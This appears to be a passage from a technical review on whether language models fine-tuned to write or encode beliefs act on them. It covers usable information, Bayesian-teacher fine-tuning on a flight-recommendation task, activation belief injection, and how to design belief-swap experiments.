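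They also prove a case in which more data cannot help. A small correction module receives a robot policy's proposed action along with the camera images. From a human operator's takeovers, it is supposed to learn the difference between the operator's action and the proposal. It can instead predict the operator's action from scratch and subtract the proposal, which then cancels:

proposal + (predicted operator action − proposal) = predicted operator action

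According to their theorem, learning the correction and learning the whole action from scratch have the same optimum on any training set. Similarly, if the teacher's belief is a function of the history, the history-reader can ignore the belief and still reach an exact optimum, however many transcripts the teacher produces.

### What an unlimited learner could gain

Information theory has a general measure of how much a student can gain by reading the belief. It is the conditional mutual information between the action A and the belief B, given the history H:

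I(A; B | H) = (lowest action loss from H) − (lowest action loss from H and B)

"Lowest" means the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach, including predictors too large to run on any computer. If the belief is a function of the history, a predictor of unlimited size can compute the belief from the history. The two losses are then equal, and I(A; B | H) is zero.

The teacher in BOND isn't quite deterministic, because it estimates its posterior from 16 random samples. Two runs over the same dialogue can therefore produce slightly different beliefs, and a student can sometimes lower its loss by reading the belief. Suppose that on cloudy mornings the umbrella teacher writes 0.6 nine times out of ten and 0.4 otherwise, and acts on whichever number it wrote. A student that predicts from the clouds alone can do no better than give packing a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of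 0.47 bits on those mornings. A student that also reads the number can reduce that loss to zero.

If the noise had turned 0.6 into 0.7, the teacher would have packed the umbrella either way, and the belief would not have helped predict the action. The campsite game is closer to this case because the planner's choice seldom depends on the posterior. I(A; B | H) was therefore probably close to zero for Cui and Lin's student, which fits the small effect of their swaps.

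### What a limited learner could gain

A real network's limits can make the belief useful to read even when it adds no information to the history. Suppose the umbrella agent receives a forecast of "rain" or "dry", then a message that marks the forecast as straight or reversed. All four combinations are equally common. The teacher works out what the forecast means, writes 0.9 or 0.1 as the probability of rain, and packs the umbrella if it wrote 0.9. The belief is a function of the two messages, so I(A; B | H) is zero.

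Suppose the student is a logistic regression, which can only give each message a weight and add the weights up. Neither message alone is evidence for or against rain, and no pair of weights can capture what the messages indicate together. Given only the history, the student can do no better than assign each action a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. If it also reads the written belief, 0.9 or 0.1, it can predict the action almost perfectly. The written belief therefore lowers this student's loss by about 1 bit, though it would not help an unlimited learner.

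Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide the measure for such cases. They restrict the learner to a set V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Usable information, or predictive V-information, is the drop in the lowest loss that a predictor in V can reach:

I_V(X → Y) = (lowest loss in V for Y without X) − (lowest loss in V for Y with X)

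If V contains every possible predictor, this reduces to ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show the difference. A reader with unlimited computation could decrypt an intercepted message, so the encrypted text contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does. A reader with realistic computing power can use almost none of that information until somebody decrypts the message. Processing data can never add Shannon information about something else, but it can add usable information.

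A written belief can do for a student what decryption does for the reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes this point about computed features in general, which create no new information but can make existing information easier to use. The relevant quantity for a belief-writing student is the conditional version, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the information usable beyond what another variable supplies:

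I_V(B → A | H) = (lowest action loss in V from H) − (lowest action loss in V from H and B)

In the forecast example it equals 1 bit, while I(A; B | H) is 0. The same distinction matters when measuring written reasoning. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) defines the usefulness of a reasoning chain as its conditional mutual information with the answer, given the question. But the paper estimates this from an actual language model's uncertainty as the model reads the chain, so the estimates are closer to usable information and can be positive even where the true conditional mutual information is zero.

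In the forecast example, a logistic regression that can't compute the action from the messages can't compute the belief from them either. It can still learn to act on the belief during training, because the belief in its input is always the teacher's. When it has to write its own belief, it will write 0.9 or 0.1 at random and then act on whichever it wrote, so its actions will match its beliefs perfectly even though those beliefs are useless. To avoid this, the student must be able to reach the belief through steps that are each within its ability. A language model can sometimes do this by writing the steps out, since each token it writes becomes input for the next one.

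On this account, a student will rely on its written belief if the action is hard to compute from the history and easy to compute from the belief. The first condition doesn't hold for deciding whether to accept offers in the campsite game, because a student can match most human decisions by accepting nearly every offer.

### Belief-writing students on three puzzles

Li and colleagues trained students with and without written beliefs on tasks that differ only in this respect, using the same episodes and training recipe for both.

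In Circuit Decoding, three hidden logic circuits have 24 output bits in total. The student may ask for 18 of the bits and must deduce the others from the number and kinds of gates. In Movie Recommendation, the student asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommends one of 40 films that the user hasn't seen. It succeeds only if it picks the user's favourite. In Word Guess, the student looks for a secret five-letter word in a list of 40, and after each guess learns which letters are right, misplaced or absent.

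| Task and measure | What the belief-writing student writes | Action-only student | Belief-writing student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Decoding, share solved | A probability for each of the 24 bits | 0.920 | 0.927 | 1.000 |
| Movie Recommendation, share of best films found | Eight preference weights, and finally a score for each film | 0.085 | 0.345 | 0.410 |
| Word Guess, average attempts (lower is better) | The feedback by letter, a verdict on each remaining word, and the survivors | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

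In Circuit Decoding, the student only has to copy 18 of the 24 bits of the answer from replies in the history, and writing the belief made no detectable difference there. To choose a film, by contrast, the student has to infer eight weights from ten comparisons, compute 40 scores and find the highest. If the scores are written out, it only has to find the highest. In Word Guess, the action-only student failed to find the secret in 155 of 400 episodes. In 150 of those, its guesses had ruled out every other word, so the history contained the information it needed but the student couldn't use it.

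The pattern fits the usable-information account, but one result complicates it. Li and colleagues also trained Circuit Decoding students on a teacher that used exact Bayesian inference. Writing the belief raised these students' success from 0.643 to 0.840, though it had made no difference to the other teacher's students on the same puzzle. How hard the history is to use evidently depends on what the student has learned as well as on the task.

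To find out where the action-only film student went wrong, Li and colleagues replaced its questions and its final choice separately. In some runs, the student made its recommendation from the teacher's ten questions and answers. In others, they used a near-exact Bayesian calculation to make the recommendation from the student's own transcript.

| Who asked the questions | Who made the final choice | Share of best films found |
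|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 0.085 |
| Teacher | Student | 0.085 |
| Student | Bayesian calculation | 0.305 |
| Teacher | Bayesian calculation | 0.473 |
| Teacher | Teacher | 0.410 |

Better questions did not improve the student's score, but a better final choice more than tripled it. In another check, Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes of the unseen films among the titles. A student that computed scores should then have recommended the title that now had its preferred attributes. Action-only students did this in only 4% to 22% of episodes, depending on their teacher, so they had learned to produce recommendations without learning the calculation behind them.

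These interventions locate the missing calculation in the action-only student. They don't test whether the belief-writing student uses what it writes, and Li and colleagues never replaced a written belief with a different one. The higher scores therefore suggest, but don't prove, that the student uses its written belief. Learning to write beliefs might also improve the model's internal representation of the task, which the model could then use directly to choose an action. On Circuit Decoding, the belief-writing format had about eleven times as many training tokens as the action-only format. The extra tokens also let the model do more computation before it acts. In the film task, the belief-writing student also asked better questions, repeating 30% of them compared with 51% for the action-only student, so not all of its gain came from the final choice.

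Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the formats, although Li and colleagues trained only one student per condition. Two of their Word Guess teachers happened to make identical guesses, so the students of those teachers were in effect repeat runs. The two action-only runs differed by 3.8 attempts and the two belief-writing runs by 0.3, while the formats differed by nearly 16.

The students' mistakes come closer to a swap than their scores do. The belief-writing circuit student failed 20 times after the replies had left only one possible answer. In 15 of those failures, its written belief already had the wrong bit, and in 12 of those 15 the final answer copied it. The student of the exact Bayesian teacher had 40 such failures and copied the wrong belief in all of them. In the failures where the written belief contradicted the history, the action nearly always matched the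 belief. A student that read the replies correctly and answered from them would have got these right. But nobody set the wrong bit from outside, so one internal error could have produced both the wrong belief and the wrong answer, as in the agent with a shared internal belief.

A student trained on an early version of the Word Guess format behaved much like the logistic regression that wrote its beliefs at random. The format made the student list the surviving words without first checking them letter by letter. It could not work out the list directly because its tokenizer breaks words into chunks that hide individual letters (ENACT becomes EN and ACT). On the second turn, its list was right in 2 of 98 cases. It then picked the last surviving word and repeated it until its attempts ran out, so it averaged 31.9 attempts, about as bad as the model before fine-tuning. After Li and colleagues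 had the student spell out the words and write a verdict on each, the average on the same 100 episodes fell to 3.1.

### Harder tasks and less predictable teachers

Experiments that edit a model's written reasoning support the prediction about difficulty, though in models not trained to report beliefs. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly, altered one step of its written reasoning, deleted the rest and had the model continue. The model followed the altered step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. Its unaided accuracy on these sets fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%.

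Jia and Mu repeated the comparison with numerical edits alone, because the mathematics edits had changed numbers or operations while the others had changed claims. The rate was 16 times as high on difficult multi-step arithmetic as on school mathematics. Words from the edit turned up more often in the continuations that went wrong, which suggests that the model was using the altered content and not just failing after any disturbance, as a model near the limit of its ability might. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model for BOND and for Li and colleagues' students, showed the same rise with difficulty.

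Imitation can also leave a student depending heavily on its own text. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that models favoured on multiple-choice questions before and after reasoning. Students distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The distilled students were also less certain before they began, as one would expect if they found it hard to answer without reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar shift in a medical model. The average probability that the model gave its eventual answer before writing any reasoning fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after distillation. Neither experiment replaced the student's text with text that contradicted the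 question, so neither shows how these students would respond to such a conflict.

Different teachers may partly explain the contrast with BOND. A language model that samples its reasoning can reach different answers to the same question on different runs, and its answer usually agrees with the reasoning it has just written. The reasoning then carries information about the answer that the question doesn't, so I(A; B | H) is above zero and even an unlimited learner would lower its loss by reading the reasoning. A Bayesian program that always writes the same posterior for the same history is different, because an unlimited learner could work out the posterior from the history and would gain nothing by reading it. The program's exactness makes its beliefs accurate but also removes the variation from which a student could learn that the action depends on them.

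## Does it matter what the model is fine-tuned to imitate?

Unlike Cui and Lin's student, which had a written belief to copy, a student that sees only its teacher's choices is trained to infer a belief only as far as this helps it predict the next choice. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on two kinds of choices, those of an ideal Bayesian assistant and those that turned out to be right. Tsvilodub and colleagues then examined these models' activations to find out whether the models encoded beliefs about the user and acted on them.

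### The flight task

A simulated user wants help choosing flights. In each of five rounds, the model reads the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, then recommends one. The user then names the flight they prefer. The hidden state is the user's preferences, which give each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A flight's utility is the sum of its feature values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied by its weight.

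Suppose a user gives price a weight of −1, duration −0.5 and the other features 0. A flight with duration 0.2 and price 0.5 has a utility of −0.1 − 0.5 = −0.6. A second flight with duration 0.8 and price 0.3 has a utility of −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7, so the user takes the first flight although it costs more.

Each user has four weights with five possible values each, which gives 624 combinations after excluding the one where every weight is zero. The Bayesian assistant starts by treating all 624 as equally likely. A user always chooses the best flight according to their weights, so each choice rules out the combinations that would have led to a different flight, and the rest remain equally likely. The assistant averages the remaining combinations and recommends the flight with the highest utility under that average. Because utility is linear in the weights, this is also the flight with the highest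 expected utility. After five rounds, the assistant picks the user's favourite from three new flights 81% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues generated ten dialogues for each user, 6,240 in all, and computed the loss only on the assistant's replies. In one version of the dialogues, the replies were the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds. In the other, they came from an "oracle" that had access to the user's preferences and was always right. Both versions contain the same evidence about the user, because the user's true choice appears as feedback in each.

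| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on true answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The table gives the share of users' favourites that each model identified after five rounds. Guessing would identify 33%. Models trained to imitate the fallible teacher predicted the true answers better than models trained on the true answers themselves. The advantage carried over to choosing hotels (66% against 53% for Gemma) and to shopping for real products (73% against 61%). These tasks all involve inferring a user's tastes from their choices. Li and colleagues found little transfer when they held out one of their three puzzles, which have less in common with each other.

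### Behaviour and encoded beliefs

Tsvilodub and colleagues set four requirements for calling a model a Bayesian decision-maker, each more demanding than the one before:

- it recommends what the Bayesian assistant would recommend
- its activations encode the assistant's beliefs
- its recommendation depends on the encoded belief
- it gets from the belief to the recommendation by expected utility

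The main comparison is between the two fine-tuned versions of Gemma. The Bayes-trained model agreed with the assistant on 84% of recommendations and the answer-trained model on 69%. That gap is expected, since the Bayes-trained model learned from the assistant, but its mistakes were also more Bayesian. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the answer-trained model. Its uncertainty also followed the assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the answer-trained model.

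For the second requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the assistant's belief about each feature from the activations. They scored the probes by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The best divergence for the belief after four rounds was 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the answer-trained one. After five rounds, it was 0.35 and 0.45. An even spread over the five possible weights would score between 0.62 and 0.77 on the four-round belief, depending on the feature, and the original Gemma did hardly better. Both kinds of fine-tuning therefore produced an encoded belief, which was more accurate after Bayesian fine-tuning.

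### Injecting a belief

To test whether the models used these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues carried out a belief swap inside the network. For each feature and direction, such as a strong preference for low prices, they took the 500 training dialogues in which the assistant held that belief most firmly and averaged the model's activations over them. The average, *v*, served as a prototype of the belief. They then ran the model on a new dialogue and mixed the prototype into its activations *h*:

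new *h* = (1 − α) *h* + α *v*, with α = 0.5

They made this edit at the token that gives the user's feedback in round four and at the next 32 tokens, in layers 18 to 25 of Gemma's 42. It therefore came after the model had read four rounds of evidence and before it made its last recommendation. As a control, they injected a random vector of the same size.

Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the assistant the same new belief by setting its weight for that feature to 1 or −1. Its recommendation changed in 31% to 38% of cases, depending on the feature and direction. This is the required change rate, which Cui and Lin's experiment lacked. The balanced accuracy is the average of the model's scores on two groups of cases, those where the assistant switched flights and those where it stayed. When the assistant switched, the model was right only if it switched to the same flight. A model that never changes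 its recommendation gets 0.5.

The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the answer-trained model 0.52. (Tsvilodub and colleagues' breakdown by feature and direction averages 0.54 for the answer-trained model.) The random vector barely changed any answers, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect. In the upper layers, probes could still decode the belief, but injecting a new belief had no effect.

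When the Bayes-trained model failed to follow the assistant, it had usually kept its old recommendation. It changed its recommendation in 66% of the cases that called for the smallest changes in belief and in 88% of those that called for the largest. When it did switch, it chose the right flight about 84% of the time, regardless of the size of the change in belief.

The intervention had to be large. Editing one token in one layer had no effect. In trials on a single feature, replacing the activations completely (α = 1) produced 28% of the required changes at four tokens across eight layers, and 60% at 32 tokens in a single layer. Another experiment suggests why. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the connections the model uses to draw on earlier tokens. When each recommendation could use only the latest feedback, as in a running update, agreement with the assistant fell from 0.84 to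 0.56. When the final recommendation could draw on all the earlier rounds directly, agreement fell only to 0.68. The model seems to gather much of its evidence again when it needs it, so the belief may not be stored in any one place. If so, an injected belief would compete with four rounds of unedited evidence, and 0.77 could understate how much the model relies on its beliefs.

However, a prototype built from users who want cheap flights might carry a simple tendency to pick cheap flights rather than a belief that the user wants them. The two are hard to tell apart in this task, because believing that the user likes something is always a reason to recommend it. Asking the edited model which flight the user would most dislike would help to separate them, since only a belief should reverse the choice.

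### Exchanging beliefs and adding a planner

The answer-trained model's low score has at least two possible explanations. Its prototypes might be poor because they come from a model with less accurate beliefs, or it might make little use of any belief. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore injected each model's prototypes into the other. The answer-trained model's balanced accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with the Bayes-trained model's prototypes, while the Bayes-trained model's fell from 0.77 to 0.61 with the answer-trained model's prototypes.

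Both explanations seem to be partly right. Better beliefs helped the answer-trained model, but it still fell well short of 0.77. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and tokens to suit the Bayes-trained model, and a vector from one network may not fit another exactly, even when both were fine-tuned from the same base model. The 0.61 is evidence against the idea that the answer-trained model ignores its beliefs entirely. So is its ordinary performance, since it could hardly agree with the assistant 69% of the time without inferring something about the user.

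In the last test, Tsvilodub and colleagues used an explicit planner to turn each model's belief into a recommendation. They decoded the belief with the probes and applied the assistant's own choice rule to it. If a model already does this step as well as the planner, the planner should not increase its agreement with the assistant. Agreement rose by 0.02, to 0.86, for the Bayes-trained model and by 0.09, to 0.78, for the answer-trained model.

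These figures let us roughly divide the 0.15 gap between the two models. When both use the same planner, a gap of 0.08 remains, which reflects the quality of their beliefs. The other 0.07 reflects how the models use those beliefs, which includes how well they read and score the flights. The planner receives the exact features of each flight and makes no arithmetic errors, so some of its gain may come from doing this better. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect that noise in how the models represent the options is part of the problem. A linear probe can also miss information that the model uses.

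### Other base models

Tsvilodub and colleagues repeated much of this with Llama and Qwen. The table shows agreement with the assistant. For Llama and Qwen, the figures without the planner are calculated by subtracting the reported gains from the figures with it.

| Base model | Bayes-trained, alone | Bayes-trained, with planner | Answer-trained, alone | Answer-trained, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
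| Gemma | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Llama | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Qwen | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Llama shows the same pattern as Gemma. In Qwen, the planner helped both fine-tuned versions about equally, so Bayesian training improved Qwen's beliefs but showed no sign of improving its use of them. The injection results are consistent with this. Injections worked best in the Bayes-trained Gemma, less well in Llama, and hardly better than chance in Qwen, even in the best window of layers. Tsvilodub and colleagues say the advantage of Bayesian training holds across base models. This is true for accuracy and encoded beliefs, but they compare the two training targets on injection only in Gemma.

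The Gemma result still shows that SFT does not rule out belief-to-action coupling. Both versions came from SFT on the same base model with the same procedure, and one of them changed its recommendations largely as an injected belief required. A teacher's transcripts may not determine whether a student uses its belief, but a particular student can come to use it anyway. The choice of target can make this more likely, although the Qwen result shows that a Bayesian target doesn't guarantee it.

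### Why true answers might teach less

Qiu and colleagues expected the assistant's guesses to be better to fine-tune on. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that imitating best guesses should teach a model to maintain uncertainty. It is not obvious why it would, because the assistant's reply names one flight and doesn't show how close the decision was.

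The oracle's answers are correct, but they are noisy to a student that has seen only the dialogue. Suppose that after one round, 60% of the preference combinations still consistent with the dialogue favour flight A and 40% favour flight B. Over many users with this history, the oracle chooses A 60% of the time and B the rest. Even the best possible student has a loss of 0.97 bits on the choice, and many of its training examples pull it towards B. The Bayesian assistant gives the same recommendation every time for this history, so a student that reproduces its calculation can reduce the loss to zero.

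*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of the first half of this. A student that imitates a teacher with privileged information learns the average of the teacher's actions over all the situations the student can't tell apart. In the paper's example, there are four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the student can learn only by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. A student imitating this teacher learns to pick among those three doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3, and never learns the code.

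That failure requires a safe action that an informed teacher never takes, and the flight task has none. In that task, the average of the true answers is the probability that each flight is the user's favourite, which is what a student needs to know. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain how training on sampled outcomes from many tasks produces near-optimal Bayesian predictors, and *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates the result for current networks. With enough capacity and training, a student fine-tuned on true answers should therefore learn Bayesian prediction too.

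The handicap more likely lies in the learning. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, prove that training on true labels and training on exact class probabilities have the same ideal solution, provided the student can represent it. Every example fits that solution when the student trains on the probabilities, but individual true labels keep pushing the student away from it. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the flight assistant, which supplies only a choice instead of probabilities. Still, a choice that is always the same for the same history removes the same kind of noise.

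Two of Qiu and colleagues' control experiments fit this account. In one, they replaced 40% of the oracle's answers with random wrong ones, roughly matching the assistant's error rate. The student's accuracy fell from 61% to 45%, so mistakes alone don't help. In the other, they gave the assistant a false prior, the reverse of Gemma's assumptions about what travellers want. Its student still reached 66%, more than the student trained on the true answers. A teacher can evidently be useful even if it starts from wrong assumptions, as long as it draws its conclusions from evidence the student can see.

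Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement with more training examples, which fits less well with the noise explanation, since extra data ought to average out noise. The dialogues also differ in that the oracle never errs. A model trained on its dialogues therefore never sees one in which the assistant has just made a mistake, although it makes many mistakes itself when tested.

None of this directly explains why the Bayes-trained Gemma relies more on its belief. When the teacher's answers are noisy, a student may get fairly close to the lowest possible loss with a crude rule, such as favouring whatever the last chosen flight was best at. When the teacher is consistent, the same rule may leave errors that the student can remove only by tracking the user's preferences more exactly. One way to test this explanation would be to inject beliefs into the student trained on the assistant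 with the false prior. If the teacher's consistency explains the difference, that student should respond to them too.

### Training on stated beliefs

Neither model writes a belief before it recommends a flight, so the injections concern encoded beliefs, not belief reports. Qiu and colleagues did ask their models for reports, such as a rating from 1 to 5 of how much the user cares about price. They asked in a separate branch of the dialogue so that the answer could not influence the recommendation, then used the assistant's choice rule to pick a flight from the stated preferences. For the Bayes-trained Gemma and Llama, this flight matched the model's own recommendation 81% of the time. For Qwen, it matched 35% of the time, which is about chance and a second sign that Bayesian training left Qwen's beliefs and choices poorly connected.

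One version of Gemma learned to imitate the assistant's recommendations, another learned to imitate the assistant's single most probable estimate of the user's preferences, and a third learned to imitate both.

| What Gemma learned to imitate | Accuracy of its own recommendations | Accuracy of recommendations computed from its stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 76% | 72% |
| Preference estimates | 55% | 79% |
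| Both | 78% | 79% |

The version trained only on preference estimates described users almost well enough to match the assistant's 81%, but its own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Learning to report beliefs had improved Gemma's recommendations from 37%, but the model still didn't make full use of what it could report. Before any fine-tuning, it made even less use of the beliefs it was given. When Qiu and colleagues put the assistant's posterior into its prompt in words, its accuracy rose only from 37% to 38%.

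Training on both targets closed the gap in accuracy. But as with Cui and Lin's student, good scores on both don't show that the model used the preferences it reported to choose flights.

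## How can the link be tested by changing the belief?

A belief swap could show whether Gemma used the preferences it reported. Cui and Lin's swap on BOND's student was hard to interpret because they did not report the required change rate. It would be better to calculate that rate before running the agent.

Suppose an agent directs a household robot to fetch a cup from the kitchen, the study or the bedroom. The rooms are equally far away, so the reference planner sends the robot to the most probable one. The agent writes 0.6 for the kitchen, 0.3 for the study and 0.1 for the bedroom, then sends the robot to the kitchen. The experimenter can now test it in four steps:

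1. Choose a new belief. Some new beliefs should send the planner to another room (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and others should leave its choice as it was (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).
2. Compute the planner's action under the new belief and record it.
3. Replace the agent's written belief with the new one and let the agent choose again.
4. Compare the agent's new choice with its old one and with the planner's.

Beliefs picked at random may seldom change the planner's action, as in the campsite game, so the experimenter should include enough cases where the action changes and enough where it doesn't. Leaving out near-ties also helps. If the new belief gives the study 0.41 and the kitchen 0.40, the planner moves to the study, but an agent that stays with the kitchen loses almost nothing.

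Another problem arises when the agent disagreed with the planner before the swap. If the agent wrote 0.6 for the kitchen but sent the robot to the study, it can match a swapped belief that favours the study without changing its action. The experimenter can keep only the cases where the agent first agreed with the planner, but should report how many this leaves out, because the excluded cases may be the ones where the agent ignores its belief.

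### Three scores

The results give three rates:

raw change rate = all changed actions / all swaps

correct-change rate = changes to the planner's new action / swaps that required a change

unneeded-change rate = changed actions / swaps that required no change

The table shows two imaginary agents after 100 swaps each. The first follows its written belief almost perfectly. The second ignores the belief's content, but any edit to the belief's text makes it switch 60% of the time from its first choice to one of the other two rooms at random.

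| | Belief-following agent | Disturbed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that required a change | 10 | 50 |
| Changes to the planner's new room | 9 | 15 |
| Changes to the wrong room | 0 | 15 |
| Changes when none was required | 1 | 30 |
| Raw change rate | 10% | 60% |
| Correct-change rate | 90% | 30% |
| Unneeded-change rate | 1% | 60% |

The disturbed agent's raw rate is six times as high, but this overstates its responsiveness. The other two rates show that it moves just as readily when it should stay, and that half of its changes take it to the wrong room when it should move.

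Subtracting the unneeded-change rate from the correct-change rate gives a single score, which is 0.89 for the first agent and −0.30 for the second. The score is 0 for an agent that never changes. Tsvilodub and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + score)/2 and is therefore essentially the same measure on another scale. With either measure, agents with different faults can get the same result. An agent that makes half of the required changes and no others scores 0.5 on the first measure, and so does one that makes every required change but also changes in half of the cases where it should not.

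### Ruling out other causes of change

The experimenter can measure disturbance directly by replacing the belief with text that should make no difference, such as the same belief in other words. Okcu and colleagues found that a neutral sentence in the maze agent's reasoning changed its preferred move in 9.6% of cases. A raw change rate of 10% after a real swap would therefore be weak evidence of a link for that agent. It is more useful to compare how often the agent picks the planner's new action after the swap with how often it picks that action after the neutral text. For the disturbed agent above, both rates would be 30%.

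Sampling can also change an agent's action without any edit. If an agent picks the kitchen 70% of the time and the study 30%, two unedited runs will choose different rooms with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the experimenter needs repeated runs without the edit as a baseline. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that edits a model's activations and measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another. The test averages this measure over five random seeds with the edit and five without it.

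Some of the new beliefs should be plausible and graded. A completely certain belief, like those in Cui and Lin's swaps, makes the planner's answer clear but may be unlike anything the agent saw in training, so the agent could react to the strangeness of the number or disregard it. Graded beliefs also show the probability at which an agent switches. If the experimenter moves probability from the kitchen to the study in small steps, the planner switches when the two are equal. An agent that switches only when the study reaches 0.6 does use its written belief but gives the kitchen some extra weight, perhaps because the history still suggests it. Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, ran a similar test on a model that predicts what people do in a disaster, such as whether they evacuate. They reversed strong beliefs and nearly even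 ones while holding the observations fixed, and recorded how often the predicted action changed and how far its probability moved.

The second measurement is useful because a swap can have an effect without changing the most probable action. An agent that chose the kitchen with probability 0.95 before the swap and 0.55 after it still prefers the kitchen, so its raw change rate is zero, although the belief clearly influenced it. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports a much smaller such shift in a model that predicts which of 24 places a person is heading for. The experimenters edited the person's beliefs so that the true destination was closed and similar places were open. For people who were not in the training data, the predicted probability of the true destination fell by 0.024 on average, with an interval from 0.018 to 0.030. The probability of the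 alternatives rose by only about 0.006, partly because people already believed most of them to be open, so editing those beliefs often changed nothing.

The same experiment shows why a large number of swaps can be less informative than it looks. One of its test sets has 480 episodes from only 15 people, about 32 each, and episodes from the same person tend to be similar. A standard correction divides the number of episodes by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of episodes per person and ρ is the correlation between episodes from the same person. If ρ were 0.1, an illustrative value, the 480 episodes would give about as much information as 117 independent ones.

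### Six actions with hidden targets

Jia (2026) used several of these safeguards in a large experiment, reported in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*. "Causal state binding" means that an agent's action follows the information that should decide it and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. That information can be a reason, a memory or a constraint, so the idea is broader than belief-to-action coupling.

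The model reads about an event and answers with one of six action codes: choose option A, choose option B, veto, defer, recall a prior commitment, or a code for answers that fit none of these. A rule fixes the target action before the model runs, and the prompt does not include it. Option A is the right answer at the start of every probe.

| What the prompt adds | Target action |
|---|---|
| A decisive reason for option B | Option B |
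| A conflicting earlier commitment | Recall the commitment |
| A hard constraint against the first impulse | Veto |
| A lasting commitment that supports option A | Option A |
| An irrelevant cue | Option A |

Jia scores each component by the share of its probes that the model answers with the target, minus the share of irrelevant-cue probes on which the model switches away from option A. For the first three rows, this is the rate of correct changes minus the rate of unneeded ones. The fourth row requires no change, so an agent that always answered "option A" would get a perfect score on it.

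The experiment mainly compares a structured agent, which has components for reasons, memory, vetoes and a lasting self-description, with a high-randomness agent, which lacks these components and samples more freely. It also includes two versions of the structured agent that are each missing one component. The experiment used seven collections of events and produced 57,816 scored records. The table shows scores averaged over the collections.

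| Score | Structured agent | Without reasons | Without vetoes | High randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 0.97 | −0.04 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Memory | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Vetoes | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Self-continuity | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

The structured agent averaged 0.93, compared with 0.05 for the high-randomness agent, and was ahead in all seven collections. Jia bases the statistics on those seven collections, which avoids treating 57,816 related records as independent. More tellingly, removing a component eliminated that component's score but left the others almost unchanged, whereas a general disturbance would have lowered them all.

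The comparison with the high-randomness agent is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests. Jia acknowledges that the structured agent receives more of the relevant information. On these probes, the high-randomness agent also behaved much like an agent that never changes. It left option A after an irrelevant cue only 0.1% of the time and hardly ever moved to option B when given a decisive reason. The prompt also included a rule about the missing components, and some of the gap may come from models following that rule.

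Jia therefore ran stricter controls on four open-weight models, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Mistral. Removing the structured information lowered accuracy by 0.55 on average, and substituting information from a different event lowered it by 0.90. Completely removing the deciding information reduced Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 0.998 to 0.037. A less thorough removal had lowered the four models' accuracy by only 0.04 on average, presumably because the rest of the prompt still revealed the answer. Changing a belief in one place but leaving a copy elsewhere could have a similarly small effect.

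One of Jia's smaller experiments comes closest to a belief swap. It gave two models a deciding field that belonged to another event and called for a different action. GPT-5.4-mini followed the wrong field in 96% of cases and Qwen3-max in 53%. It is unclear whether the lower figure is a fault, since a model that notices the mismatch has good reason to ignore the field.

In that experiment, the correct deciding field always named the target action, as in one example that ends with "calibrated task evidence selects ACT_B". A model can get this right by copying the action, without weighing probabilities against utilities as a planner does. Both models were perfectly accurate when they saw only the correct field, which shows that they can follow an explicit statement of what to do. This is little evidence about whether they would act correctly on a 70% chance that the cup is in the study.

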